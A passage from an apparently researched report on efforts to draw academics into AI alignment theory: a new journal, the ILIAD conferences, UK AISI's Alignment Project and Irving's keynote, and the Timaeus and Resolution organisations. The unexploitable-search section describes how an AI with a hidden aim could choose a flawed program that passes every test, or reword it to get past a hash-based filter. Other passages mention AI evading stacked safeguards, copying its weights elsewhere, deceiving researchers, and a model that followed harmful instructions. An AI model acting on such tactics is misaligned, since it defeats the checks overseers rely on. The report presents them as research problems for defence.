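The proceedings still did little for authors' careers. Authors could publish the same work elsewhere, before or after, which suited those hoping to place it in a better-known journal. But this made the proceedings a workshop publication, and the Alignment Journal's founders concede that workshops don't provide the formal publications researchers need to advance.

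### A journal with editors but no papers yet

In early 2026 the physicist Jess Riedel and the statistician Dan MacKinlay announced a full journal in *An Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026). They said they might take the first submissions in April. By September, the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors, seven advisers and funding for its first year, but it was only starting to invite selected authors to submit. At least four senior editors have university posts, and the advisers include Conitzer and Tsimerman. The managing editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October. There is no sign that they have done so, or that the journal has published a paper.

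The journal is archival, meaning its version of a paper is permanent and the author can't publish the same work in another journal. Universities give more credit for this kind of publication. But until the journal has a reputation, authors take a risk by giving it a good paper. The risk is greatest for young academics, who could also benefit most from the journal.

The journal's founders also want to pay reviewers much more than ODYSSEY offered. As a starting point, they suggest $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. Someone who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper in two weeks, and then the abstract, would earn $1,500. Most government researchers, and foreign graduate students on education visas, would have to refuse the money, but they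 could ask the journal to give it to charity.

Comments under MacKinlay and Riedel's announcement show how hard it is to write for both audiences. One reader asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, since most of the key questions in alignment still lack basic concepts. The reply was that even "a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal in a technical field, but that a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that matters. These concerns are hard to reconcile because papers on questions that nobody has defined are the least likely to impress a mathematics department.

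Another reader thought the announcement was written for users of LessWrong, the forum where alignment researchers post much of their work, and not for academics. The reader listed phrases such as "status-chasing bottleneck" and "counterfactually positive impact". The journal's team replied that they weren't aiming at LessWrong and that "it's just how we tend to talk". They promised to sound more conventional.

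### Who came

The organisers have not published a breakdown of attendees by field or experience. They named 11 speakers before the first conference, and almost all of them already worked on alignment. Crutchfield was the clearest exception. Of the 14 people listed on the ODYSSEY homepage, only Simon DeDeo, of Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute, and the computer scientist Daniel Polani appear to be established academics from other fields.

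Crutchfield had good reason to be interested, because alignment researchers were already using his work. Gietelink Oldenziel writes that the research organisations Simplex and Timaeus each base their agenda on mathematics "handed down from a bearded ur-figure", Crutchfield for Simplex and Watanabe for Timaeus. Like Watanabe at the 2023 summit, Crutchfield had an audience that wanted to apply his theory. He also agreed to attend ODYSSEY, although the later homepage doesn't list him. Neither conference seems to have led him to start alignment research of his own.

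We can learn little from these lists about the other hundred or so attendees. Many may have been young mathematicians and physicists. They impressed Wentworth (2024), who led one of the tracks. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that most alignment researchers resemble a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth's explanation is a kind of natural selection. He imagines Alice, who works on a hard problem for a few months, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob chooses an easier problem, produces something, and keeps his funding. In an invented example, 100 newcomers split evenly between the two problems, and 10% of those on the hard one stay, compared with 60% of those on the easy one. Of the 35 who remain, 30 work on the easy problem, although nobody decided that it mattered more.

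In Wentworth's experience, physicists are the most likely to see a way to approach the hard problems, and most people at ILIAD could see one. He would therefore recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and keep them in a community mostly separate from the rest of the field.

Wentworth was describing people the organisers had chosen, at an event he helped to lead, and he doesn't say how many were new to alignment. A later reviewer of the essay also disputed his diagnosis, arguing that what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is often just a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. The reviewer noted that ILIAD regulars disagreed about the essay. Kosoy liked it, but Gietelink Oldenziel complained that Wentworth had made no effort to understand the work he was criticising.

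### A yearly reunion and a separate way in

ILIAD appears to hold a community together. Of the 11 speakers named in 2024, 8 are on at least one of the two lists of people expected at ODYSSEY. Alignment theorists are scattered among small organisations and a few universities, so a fixed week each year gives them an audience and a reason to finish their work. Without the conference, there would probably be no proceedings and perhaps no journal.

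The same loyalty makes it harder to admit outsiders, because when applicants outnumber places, each returning regular takes a place that a newcomer could have had. Wentworth's separate community would also work against the purpose of the proceedings, which was to connect alignment with academia. The larger AENEID had room for both regulars and newcomers, if the organisers filled it as planned.

The organisers also built other programs for recruiting. Iliad is now an organisation as well as a conference. With PIBBSS, a fellowship program for researchers from other fields, it offered a six-week residency that would pay people at doctoral or postdoctoral level $6,000 to $15,000 (*Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, 2025). In 2026 it replaced the residency with a month-long course, the Intensive, and a three-month mentored fellowship (Iliad, *Announcing*, 2026). Iliad describes the April course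 as having 20 modules, one per teaching day, covering both alignment and the mathematics of learning.

Iliad scheduled a three-week version of the course for 10 to 28 August 2026, immediately after AENEID and at the same venue. A mathematician who attended the conference could stay in Berkeley to study the field in more depth, with $5,000 towards travel and housing. FAR.AI's workshops don't offer a similar follow-on course, and the Simons Institute's safety workshop came too late in its special year to lead into one.

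Iliad chooses students for their mathematical strength, but its standard is lower than Wentworth's. One applicant asked whether a physics degree and some courses in proofs would be enough, and was told yes, "Claude can fill in the rest". Few professors could spend a month on the course and then three on a fellowship, so these programs will mostly attract people early in their careers. In August, Iliad announced three extra groups of fellows for the autumn and winter, saying that it had many strong applicants and that it thought little time was left before very powerful AI. The summer fellowship ended that month, so nobody will know until at least August 2027 how many of its fellows are still working on alignment a year later.

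## The UK AI Security Institute's conference and grant fund, 2025 to 2026

Iliad's courses mostly attract people at the start of their careers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wanted established experts from other fields, and in 2025 it had money to pay for their research. It invited them to a conference in London, wrote lists of problems for their disciplines, and set up a grant fund called the Alignment Project.

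UK AISI's alignment team explained its plan in spring 2025. The team would take a proposed way of aligning AI and sketch a safety case for it, meaning a structured argument that the resulting system would be safe. It would then turn the gaps in the sketch into separate problems, and find and fund people with the right skills who weren't yet working on alignment. The team thought that existing problems alone could occupy about ten times as many theorists as the field then had.

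### How the institute looked for outsiders

The fund opened on 30 July 2025. Nine days later, Geoffrey Irving posted *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) in an online forum for users of Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The conference was invitation-only, but he told anyone interested to email a colleague. He wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning theory and software verification to work on safety, "including people who have not worked in the space before". Lean users could help secure the software that safety depends on, or check proofs about safety itself.

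The only public reply in the archived thread was "Curious. Why complexity theory?" Irving answered with links to the institute's list of problems. Others may have written by email, as he had asked, so we can't tell how well the invitation worked.

Irving gave the conference dates as 29 to 31 October, but *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, the write-up of his keynote, dates the talk to 28 October. The announced dates are probably right, and either the write-up is off by one day or Irving spoke the day before the main program. The last day is fairly certain, because the slides for another talk, Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (2025), are dated 31 October. FAR.AI helped organise the conference but does not include it in its list of *Past Events*, and there seems to be no public guest list or attendance figure.

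### Adversaria and Basinland

Irving argued in the keynote that nobody knows how hard alignment is, or even what kind of problem it is. In 1995, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which unproved conjectures are true. Irving borrowed this approach and described two worlds.

In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem, where training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people asked for and what they meant. Irving gave a small example in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If engineers train a Go program only against a weak opponent, it learns bad habits that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. People who can no longer follow an AI's work are like the weak opponent.

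In Basinland, alignment is still hard, but nothing actively resists it. Training moves a system like a ball rolling over hilly ground until it settles in one of several basins. If developers get the system close enough to a good basin, further training, done partly by AI, will bring it the rest of the way. They can then make some mistakes and still succeed, and their main task is to find the good basins.

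If a company has three independent safeguards that each catch 90% of failures, together they miss only one failure in 1,000. Engineers in Basinland can rely on this kind of calculation. In Adversaria, the AI looks for a failure that gets past all three, so the calculation only makes people overconfident. Irving thought Adversaria would require more time, a much deeper science of intelligence, and tighter limits on deployment.

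He didn't claim to know which world we are in, and said that how people train and deploy AI may determine the answer. He favoured methods that would help in either world, such as interpretability. He also wanted researchers to find questions whose answers would distinguish the two, such as which kinds of training produce alignment that lasts. He admitted that these questions are not yet precise.

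Unlike Impagliazzo's worlds, Irving's aren't distinguished by exact mathematical statements. The same AI could also be forgiving of mistakes while people can check its work and become adversarial once they can't. Irving called his worlds extremes, and in the interview he worried about a sudden change of this kind. The distinction is therefore more useful for planning research than as a hypothesis to test today.

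### Would a few ideas be enough?

Irving estimates that people have spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment research, most of it on a handful of approaches, so he thinks a new approach is more likely to change the field than it would be in an older subject. His main example is public-key cryptography. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to agree on a key beforehand. Public-key methods removed that requirement by using operations that are easy to perform but hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product if they are large enough.

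The example suits Irving's purpose in one respect, because cryptography lets people protect themselves from opponents with far more computing power. Nobody can say exactly what an aligned AI is, but cryptographers also made progress before they had an exact definition of their goal. They had public-key methods in the 1970s, and Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave the now-standard definition of secure encryption only in the early 1980s. Goldwasser is now one of the fund's expert advisers, according to UK AISI.

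The analogy is weaker when a method fails. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have spent years trying to break it, and they replace it when someone succeeds. Irving told 80,000 Hours that alignment researchers may get only one attempt with a superintelligent system. He also chose a problem that a new idea solved. Theorists have had many good ideas about whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open after more than fifty years.

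A small number of approaches also doesn't mean that easy ideas remain. There could be few approaches because, as in John Wentworth's account, people try alignment's hard problems, get nowhere and leave. Irving's examples show that a few ideas can transform a subject, but not how likely this is in alignment. They are a reasonable argument for funding many different projects, as the institute did, and Irving acknowledged a real chance that none of them will work.

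### Turning a worry into a problem

Irving also argued that well-posed problems motivate scientists, and that many experts may stay away from alignment because they don't know which problems need their skills. He wanted alignment researchers to write problems in the language of each discipline and to admit what each formal version leaves out. The fund's projects range from complexity theory and cryptography to economics and cognitive science, according to OpenAI, one of its donors. For each problem on its complexity theory list, UK AISI gives a summary, explains why the problem matters, and suggests reading. It usually includes smaller questions as well.

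One of these problems is called unexploitable search. When someone asks an AI for research advice or software, many answers may be acceptable, and the AI might choose one that helps it cause harm later. Suppose 1,000 programs would pass every test, and one contains a hidden weakness. An AI that chose at random would pick the weak program once in 1,000 times, but an AI with a hidden aim could pick it every time, and the tests would not reveal this.

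Developers can't list every aim an AI might have. But they don't need to know the aim if they can make sure that the AI's choices serve it no better than random choices would. Let g be a score that measures how well an answer serves some hidden aim. One natural way to write the requirement is

> average of g over the AI's choices ≈ average of g over all acceptable answers

for every g that the AI is able to pursue. In the example, g is 1 for the weak program and 0 for the others. The right side is 0.001, but the left side is 1 if the AI always picks the weak program. The institute leaves the exact definition open, so finding a better one is part of the problem.

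UK AISI also explains why an obvious way to limit the AI's choice of answers fails. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random. Developers could accept only answers whose hash, written in binary, ends in ten zeros, as happens for about one text in 1,024. But the AI could keep the weak program and reword its comments, and after about 1,000 versions it would probably find one that qualifies. The restriction has to apply to the substance of an answer instead of its wording.

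A cryptographer can start on that question straight away, but the formal version leaves things out. It assumes that people can recognise an acceptable answer, and even a random choice will sometimes be harmful.

Some worries are harder to translate. When the institute's team published its plan, a commenter objected that some concepts are too large to define first and apply later. The commenter gave the example of systematic human error, meaning mistakes that people make reliably and an AI could exploit, and asked what error wouldn't count as systematic given a detailed enough picture of how people think.

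The team replied that theorists could assume people are wrong about a small, unknown share of the questions an AI might ask them. A debate between AIs should then report uncertainty whenever errors in that share could reverse the result. Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, people are wrong about 1% of them, and the result depends on a majority of 101 answers. Up to ten of those answers could be wrong, which could reverse a majority of 55 to 46 but not one of 70 to 31. This gives theorists something to work on, though the team conceded that it still requires a big assumption about people. A persuasive AI could also increase the share of wrong answers.

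A reader of the keynote rejected its definition of alignment as AI systems doing what people want. The reader argued that parents don't want a child to obey them for life, and that people might do better to aim for a good relationship with AI. Whether or not the reader is right, a prepared list will give less help to a newcomer who wants to challenge the question than to one who wants to answer it.

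### The value of a proof that alignment is hard

Irving argued that even if every project failed, evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would be useful to the people who decide whether to deploy AI and how much time to allow for safety. He told 80,000 Hours that complexity theorists already celebrate negative results. Three of their best-known theorems describe obstacles to settling P versus NP. Theorists may find alignment more attractive if showing that an approach won't work counts as success.

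Aran Nayebi, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, presented results of this kind at the conference. He treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement, in which people and AI systems exchange messages until their expectations about every task nearly match. Nayebi concludes that this becomes impractical with many tasks or many participants, even if every participant reasons perfectly and has unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, his procedure could take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

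Nayebi advises developers to give an AI a short, ranked list of values rather than all human values, with deference to a person who wants to switch it off ranked first. This is a good example of how an obstacle can direct research. The theorems don't prove that alignment is hopeless, because an AI could be safe without agreeing with people about everything, as Nayebi's remedy assumes. A company whose models seem to behave well might ignore a theorem about perfect reasoners. Hardness results will probably influence researchers before they influence governments or companies.

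Nayebi had written the papers before the conference, so the conference doesn't deserve credit for these results. He also acknowledges a different UK AISI fund in his slides, so he already had the institute's support.

### Sixty grants

The fund drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60. By then, new donors had raised the fund's total from £15 million to £27 million. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving later co-founded, calls it a £30 million project, but the institute gives the total as "over £27 million", so the higher figure may be rounded.

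The grants average about £450,000 per project, which pays for far more research time than many of the Future of Life Institute's grants did in 2015. OpenAI gave £5.6 million and says its money allowed the AI Security Institute to fund more projects it had already vetted. At the average size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the later donations probably paid for nearly half of the 60. This estimate is rough because individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

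UK AISI has published the winners' names but apparently not the share who are new to alignment. Anyone could estimate it by checking what the grantees had published before. The three projects the institute describes in detail are a mixed group:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing his Scientist AI. Bengio was already prominent in AI safety and is one of the fund's advisers.
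- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour. They want to know, among other things, whether making an AI remember or forget gives people new ways to control it. They look the most like newcomers.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. Silverstein had already developed the method with a colleague.

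With the 2015 grants, Open Philanthropy was concerned that researchers might describe their existing work as safety research, and the same concern applies to the Stanford project. Silverstein might have kept developing her method without the institute's money, but she would have had less reason to run the project's tests of whether the method can steer training towards aligned models.

The selection rules may not have favoured newcomers either. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Applicants got no explicit credit for being new to alignment, and reviewers looked at their track record.

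The process gave outsiders some unusual help. Each shortlisted applicant could spend four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor" before a separate panel made the final assessment. Even the 41 unsuccessful finalists had a chance to discuss an alignment problem with an expert for a month, which is more attention than an attendee at a two-day workshop would usually get.

### What the money did and what the conference did

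The conference took place too late for attendees to become interested in a problem there and then apply to the fund's first round for money to work on it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | The fund opens |
| 8 August | Irving invites Lean users to the conference |
| 10 September | Deadline for first-stage applications |
| 15 October | Deadline for full proposals |
| 29–31 October | Conference, as announced |
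| 5–19 November | Planned period for funding decisions |
| Early 2026 | The institute announces 60 awards |

Anyone who first became interested during Irving's keynote had missed the first deadline by about seven weeks. When the institute announced the awards, it promised a second round for the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. So far, then, nobody who first became interested at the conference has been able to get a grant from the Alignment Project.

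The 60 projects are better evidence that the money and the problem lists attracted researchers than that the conference did. More than 800 teams applied before the conference took place, so it can't have persuaded any of them to apply, though the invitation might have, since Irving mentioned the fund in the same message. The institute had also told the teams which problems it wanted to fund. Some would have done the same research anyway, and others may have applied mainly because grants were available.

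The conference could still have helped in ways that don't appear in the list of grants. Applicants who attended could have met possible collaborators or learned enough to change their plans before starting. There is no public record of such a case, and the useful reply to Aaronson's talk came from a reader of his blog.

It is also too early to judge the research. The institute expected projects to last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default, so many are probably still running in December 2026. It doesn't seem to have published a list of results. Grantees must report their progress to be paid and must submit a final report, so UK AISI will have better records than most organisers of alignment meetings and could publish a useful follow-up.

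### After Irving left

Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving the institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he is moving back to California for family reasons and will continue as an adviser. Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and other members of the alignment team joined him at Resolution, which also includes researchers from Timaeus.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team's work at the institute had been a bet on field building, whereas Resolution is "pivoting more to the machines" by using AI to automate much of its research. Resolution will still hire theorists, and its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* mentions a small budget for outside research. But Resolution doesn't currently plan to train people who need a lot of mentoring.

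The institute hasn't said whether these departures influenced its decision about a second round. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* still advertised a post under the heading "Alignment" for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents, so the institute had not abandoned the field. The existing grants can continue without Irving, but their holders may find it harder to get advice because some of the people who knew the problems best now work elsewhere.

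## From a summit to an organisation: Timaeus and Resolution, 2023 to 2026

Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit whose leaders had organised or taught at the 2023 summit on singular learning theory (SLT). The other founders include Irving and his colleagues from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Few alignment meetings have led so visibly to a large organisation, but most of the people involved were already working together before the summit.

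### How Timaeus began

Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) write in *Announcing Timaeus* that planning for the organisation began in June 2023, the month the summit opened. They launched it that October with a $142,000 grant and Murfet as research director, though he kept his post at the University of Melbourne. Commenting on the announcement, someone who was evidently Murfet wrote that he had plenty of experience supervising students but that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem".

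The founders wanted established scientists because alignment had too few senior researchers to supervise the young people entering it. They thought SLT could attract mathematicians, physicists and biologists by giving them concrete projects close to their own subjects. They admitted that this outreach might also speed up AI development, but argued that scientists were already starting to think about the risks, so outreach would mainly affect when they began to contribute and what they worked on.

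For newcomers, Timaeus ran online seminars, published a list of project ideas, and released a software package for estimating the learning coefficient, SLT's measure of a model's complexity. It also planned a graduate course at Melbourne for late 2024, but it isn't clear whether it ran. One result can be traced to the Melbourne hackathon of October 2023. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob studied how the learning coefficient changes with how much a network has to memorise, and Hoogland told AXRP that they found a very clean correlation. The title of their post includes the hackathon's name, which makes the connection unusually clear, but a single post doesn't show that the hackathon led to a lasting collaboration.

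In February 2024 Timaeus had six staff, paid well below the usual rates in AI safety, and was still short of senior researchers who could lead projects. A year later it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for 2025.

### Who stayed

Without a list of the summit's participants, we can follow only the people named in other records.

| Person | Part in the summit or its agenda | Later work |
|---|---|---|
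| Daniel Murfet | Taught at the summit | Joined Timaeus full-time in 2025, co-founded Resolution |
| Jesse Hoogland | Spoke and co-wrote the agenda | Ran Timaeus, co-founded Resolution |
| Stan van Wingerden | Co-wrote the agenda | Co-founded Timaeus and Resolution |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Spoke and co-wrote the agenda | Co-founded Timaeus, helped organise ILIAD |
| Susan Wei | Spoke | Co-wrote a 2024 paper with Timaeus |
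| Liam Carroll | Wrote a companion to the lectures | Co-wrote the same paper and led another in 2025 |
| Daniel Filan | Attended the lectures | Interviewed Murfet and Hoogland about SLT |

Everyone in the table except Filan was already involved with SLT before the summit. Watanabe and Shaowei Lin also spoke there, but neither was on the list of active collaborators that Timaeus published in October. There seems to be no record of what most of the other participants did afterwards.

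The best example of a newcomer is Simon Pepin Lehalleur, an algebraic geometer who was then a postdoc in Amsterdam. Timaeus listed him as a collaborator in October 2023, and he was first author on *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on alignment. The time between the two is long enough to count as lasting work. But Murfet described him to Filan as a friend, and the September 2023 workshop on SLT took place in Amsterdam with collaborators from his university. Either the friendship or the workshop could have brought him in, and it is unclear whether he attended the summit. Timaeus also listed a mathematical physicist, Calin Lazaroiu, and a neuroscientist, Tom Burns, as collaborators. Neither co-wrote either of the two papers on small language models that Timaeus and its collaborators released in 2024.

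### Watching a small model learn

The summit's agenda conjectured that networks develop in stages and that the learning coefficient can reveal them. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested this on a language model with about 3 million parameters and a second network with about 50,000. They estimated the local learning coefficient at many points during training, using the formula

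> estimated λ = nβ × (average loss at nearby weights − loss at the current weights)

where n is the number of data points and β controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low loss. For example, if nβ is 1,000 and the loss rises by 0.02 on average, the estimate is 20. For the round bowl with two parameters that the summit's lectures would call regular, the average rise is 1/(nβ), so the formula gives 1, the correct value.

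Hoogland, Wang and colleagues divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then separately checked what the language model had learned in each stage.

| Stage | Main change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 1 | It learned which token tends to follow the one before |
| 2 | It learned common sequences of several tokens |
| 3 | Some of its parts began to look back at the previous token |
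| 4 | Other parts began to continue patterns from earlier in the text |
| 5 | Training settled down |

The parts in stages 3 and 4 are attention heads, which let a model use information from earlier tokens. Suppose a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once and the word "Mrs" appears again. One head has recorded that "Dalloway" came after "Mrs", and a second head, called an induction head, uses that record to predict "Dalloway". Other researchers had already discovered this mechanism, so it was a good test of whether the stages were meaningful.

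The smaller network had to predict a number from a series of examples that all followed the same hidden rule. At first it gave the best answer it could without using the examples. It then learned to work out the rule from them, and later became more specialised to the kind of data it was trained on. Curvature statistics, a more common way to study the shape of the loss, didn't show clear boundaries between these stages.

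The experiments show only that the changes coincide, despite the word "drives" in the title. The formula also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The result is encouraging for alignment because it suggests developers could learn when to look inside a model without first knowing what they will find. But Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries between stages from the whole curve, so they haven't shown that anyone could recognise a stage early enough to stop training. They also didn't look for deception or any other dangerous ability.

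### Finding a circuit

A single number for a whole model can show that something changed, but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of a single attention head by varying only its weights and holding the rest fixed. They could also measure the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code, to see how much information the head held about it.

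The refined coefficient can be read as a measure of how quickly good settings disappear as we tolerate less loss. If a head has a coefficient of 10, halving the tolerated loss leaves only about one good setting in 1,024 (2¹⁰). With a coefficient of 2, it leaves one in 4. A head with a higher coefficient has to be set more precisely, so it contains more information.

In the same kind of small language model, heads that had the same function had similar curves throughout training. A program that sorted the heads by their curves produced the same groups as researchers who had examined what each head did. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more phrases had higher coefficients than heads that followed a simple rule.

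Wang and colleagues also predicted that code would matter more to induction heads than to heads that memorise phrases, because programmers repeat variable names and syntax, and their measurements matched the prediction. They also distinguished two induction heads that had almost identical coefficients on ordinary text. One had a much higher coefficient on code, and when they disabled it, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters. This is stronger evidence than a correlation noticed afterwards, because a different method confirmed what the coefficient had suggested about the head.

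The measurements also helped the researchers find a circuit, a group of parts that work together. They trained a one-layer network, which can learn only simple phrase patterns, and used its output as data. In the third stage, the two-layer model's first layer began to lose information about these patterns while its second layer was still gaining it, which suggested that the layers were dividing up the work. The researchers disabled heads and the connections between them, and found that some second-layer heads now relied on the first layer to match nested punctuation. For example, a quotation mark opened inside a bracket has to close before the bracket does.

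Hoogland said in the AXRP interview that his group still didn't fully understand this model, even though it is tiny. The researchers also needed several other methods to confirm the circuit, so the learning coefficient was more useful for showing them where to look than for explaining what they found. A developer who wanted to detect a plan to deceive would need help with both. Wang and colleagues can't check their estimates against true values, though they have reason to think the estimates rank the heads correctly.

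### Larger models and the question of data

By early 2025 Timaeus had applied its methods to models with billions of parameters. It had feared that larger models would need far more samples, but a few hundred were often enough for consistent estimates. *Embryology of AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Hoogland and Murfet, describes work on models with 7 billion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as the first language model Timaeus studied.

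The host said that this work could identify the moments when important circuits appeared. Murfet was more cautious, saying that small systems show clear transitions but that nobody really expects hundreds of them in a large one, where training looks much more uniform. Researchers would need finer measurements to find any structure there. This weakens the original hope of understanding a large model by listing the moments when it changed.

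The host gave an error in the training of Claude 4 as an example of what the method might prevent. Anthropic accidentally left out a set of safety data, and the model followed harmful instructions. In principle, measurements during training might have revealed the problem sooner. But Anthropic found it by testing the model's behaviour, so the example doesn't show that the learning coefficient was needed.

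Timaeus had meanwhile shifted its attention from when structure forms to how training data shape it. *You Are What You Eat* argues that most alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from, and Hoogland made the same point in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Murfet had explained to Filan why such methods might fail. A model may learn arithmetic very thoroughly because so many situations involve counting, but it learns to be helpful from far fewer examples. If conditions then change, the model may still be able to do arithmetic but stop being helpful.

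Carroll and his co-authors found a similar pattern in one of Timaeus's experiments. The small network that learns from examples sometimes adopts a general method and later replaces it with one that relies on memorised cases. SLT explains the change as a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. The network performs a statistical task and has no values, so the result supports Murfet's argument only by analogy.

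In early 2025 Timaeus hoped to demonstrate safety improvements in the most advanced models within 6 to 12 months, but there is no sign that it did. In June 2026 the founders of Resolution, including Hoogland and Murfet, wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale. That July, the models listed on Timaeus's page in a public repository included one with about a billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, so Timaeus was still doing much of its work on models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

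### Murfet leaves his professorship

Murfet gave up a tenured post at Melbourne to direct research at Timaeus, a move that MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* dates to early 2025. The move puts him at the top of the ladder of commitment, and he has explained his reasons in more detail than most academics who make such a change.

He had long ago read Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, on the difficulty of controlling machines. He thought the problem was serious but not pressing, because AI didn't work. Then the success of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on how performance improves with scale made him take deep learning seriously as a science. He told Filan that he kept his new belief that AI would work and his worry about control "in different parts of my brain". Gietelink Oldenziel's question about SLT and alignment made him connect the two.

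All this happened before or around the time of the summit. The summit most likely contributed to his career indirectly, by giving him and his colleagues an agenda and an occasion to plan an organisation. By 2025 that organisation had enough money to employ him. Someone equally persuaded but without such a job to go to might have stayed at the university.

### Sequent becomes Resolution

In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus and members of AISI's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, because a friend and former colleague had just started a company called Sequent. According to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, the new name refers both to a method for finding proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the change of coordinates that Watanabe used to calculate the learning coefficient.

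Before anyone trains a superintelligence, the founders want reasons to believe it will be safe. In particular, they want to know whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to long tasks that people can't control closely. They expect these reasons to come partly from a better science of deep learning and partly from proofs that a training method makes unsafe behaviour rare, given enough training. They would prove this under assumptions about training, not for real neural networks, and then try to make actual training come close to meeting those assumptions.

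They aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Research directors will report to Irving but choose their own topics and hire their own teams. In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base grant is $108 million, more than 700 times the size of the grant that launched Timaeus. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on the organisation's computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

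The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models. They chose to stay independent partly because they might find only obstacles to alignment, and "might need to yell" about them. Clark welcomed that independence in *Import AI 461*, although he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies they might criticise.

Later in the year Resolution added a team for agent foundations, one of ILIAD's original tracks. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* names five members, three of whom (Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant) first appear on MIRI's workshop lists between 2013 and 2015. All three are still working on alignment more than ten years later, which is good evidence that MIRI found people who would stay. But MIRI also employed them for much of that time, and the job probably did more to keep them in the field than a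 week of workshops.

### What brought the two groups together

Murfet and Irving both spoke at the Simons Institute's safety workshop in April 2025, fourteen months before the merger. Timaeus was already working with AISI on two projects that February, so the dates don't support crediting the workshop with the merger. One project was meant to find out whether SLT could distinguish a model that had memorised the answers to a test from one that could solve the problems. The other was about how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal them or a model could copy itself elsewhere.

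The founders don't mention the Simons Institute in their launch announcement. They name their experience of working together as one of the main reasons for joining forces. Edmund Lau is another link. He helped develop the method for estimating the learning coefficient as Murfet's student and later wrote up Irving's keynote at AISI's conference. The partnership had begun before the Berkeley workshop, and there is no evidence that the workshop changed its direction, though the two speakers may have had a useful conversation there.

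The founders also explain why each group needed the other. SLT might show when to intervene in training but can't specify what behaviour to aim for, which scalable oversight could do. Theorems about debate, in turn, typically apply only once neither debater can gain by changing strategy, and learning theory might show whether ordinary training ever reaches that point.

They also argue that separate organisations exchange ideas too slowly. If superintelligence is three years away, two groups that meet every six months will have about six chances to exchange ideas, and an annual conference would give them three. This is a good argument for working in the same building if the timetable is right, though a single organisation can also make everyone's ideas more alike. The founders say they want to avoid this, which is why the research directors have so much freedom.

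### The case for automating theory

Resolution plans to use AI for much of its research. Its founders thought this had become possible because AI agents had improved rapidly at programming since late 2025 and had begun to do serious mathematics. Their example was an AI's recent disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

They expect theory to help because it provides a second way to reject bad ideas. Suppose an AI proposes 100 ideas, of which 10 are right, and an experiment lets through 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 9 right ideas and 18 wrong ones. If a mathematical check is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 8 right ideas and 4 wrong ones pass both. In this invented example, the second check raises the share of remaining ideas that are right from a third to about two thirds.

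But the checks may not be independent. If the experiment and the theorem both use a poor definition of honesty, an AI could pass both and still deceive people. The founders accept that their proofs will concern simplified models and will always need experiments to support them. They also worry that AI makes mistakes that are hard to catch wherever research depends on judgment. They are not confident that automating research will work in time, even if the AIs doing it are not scheming against them.

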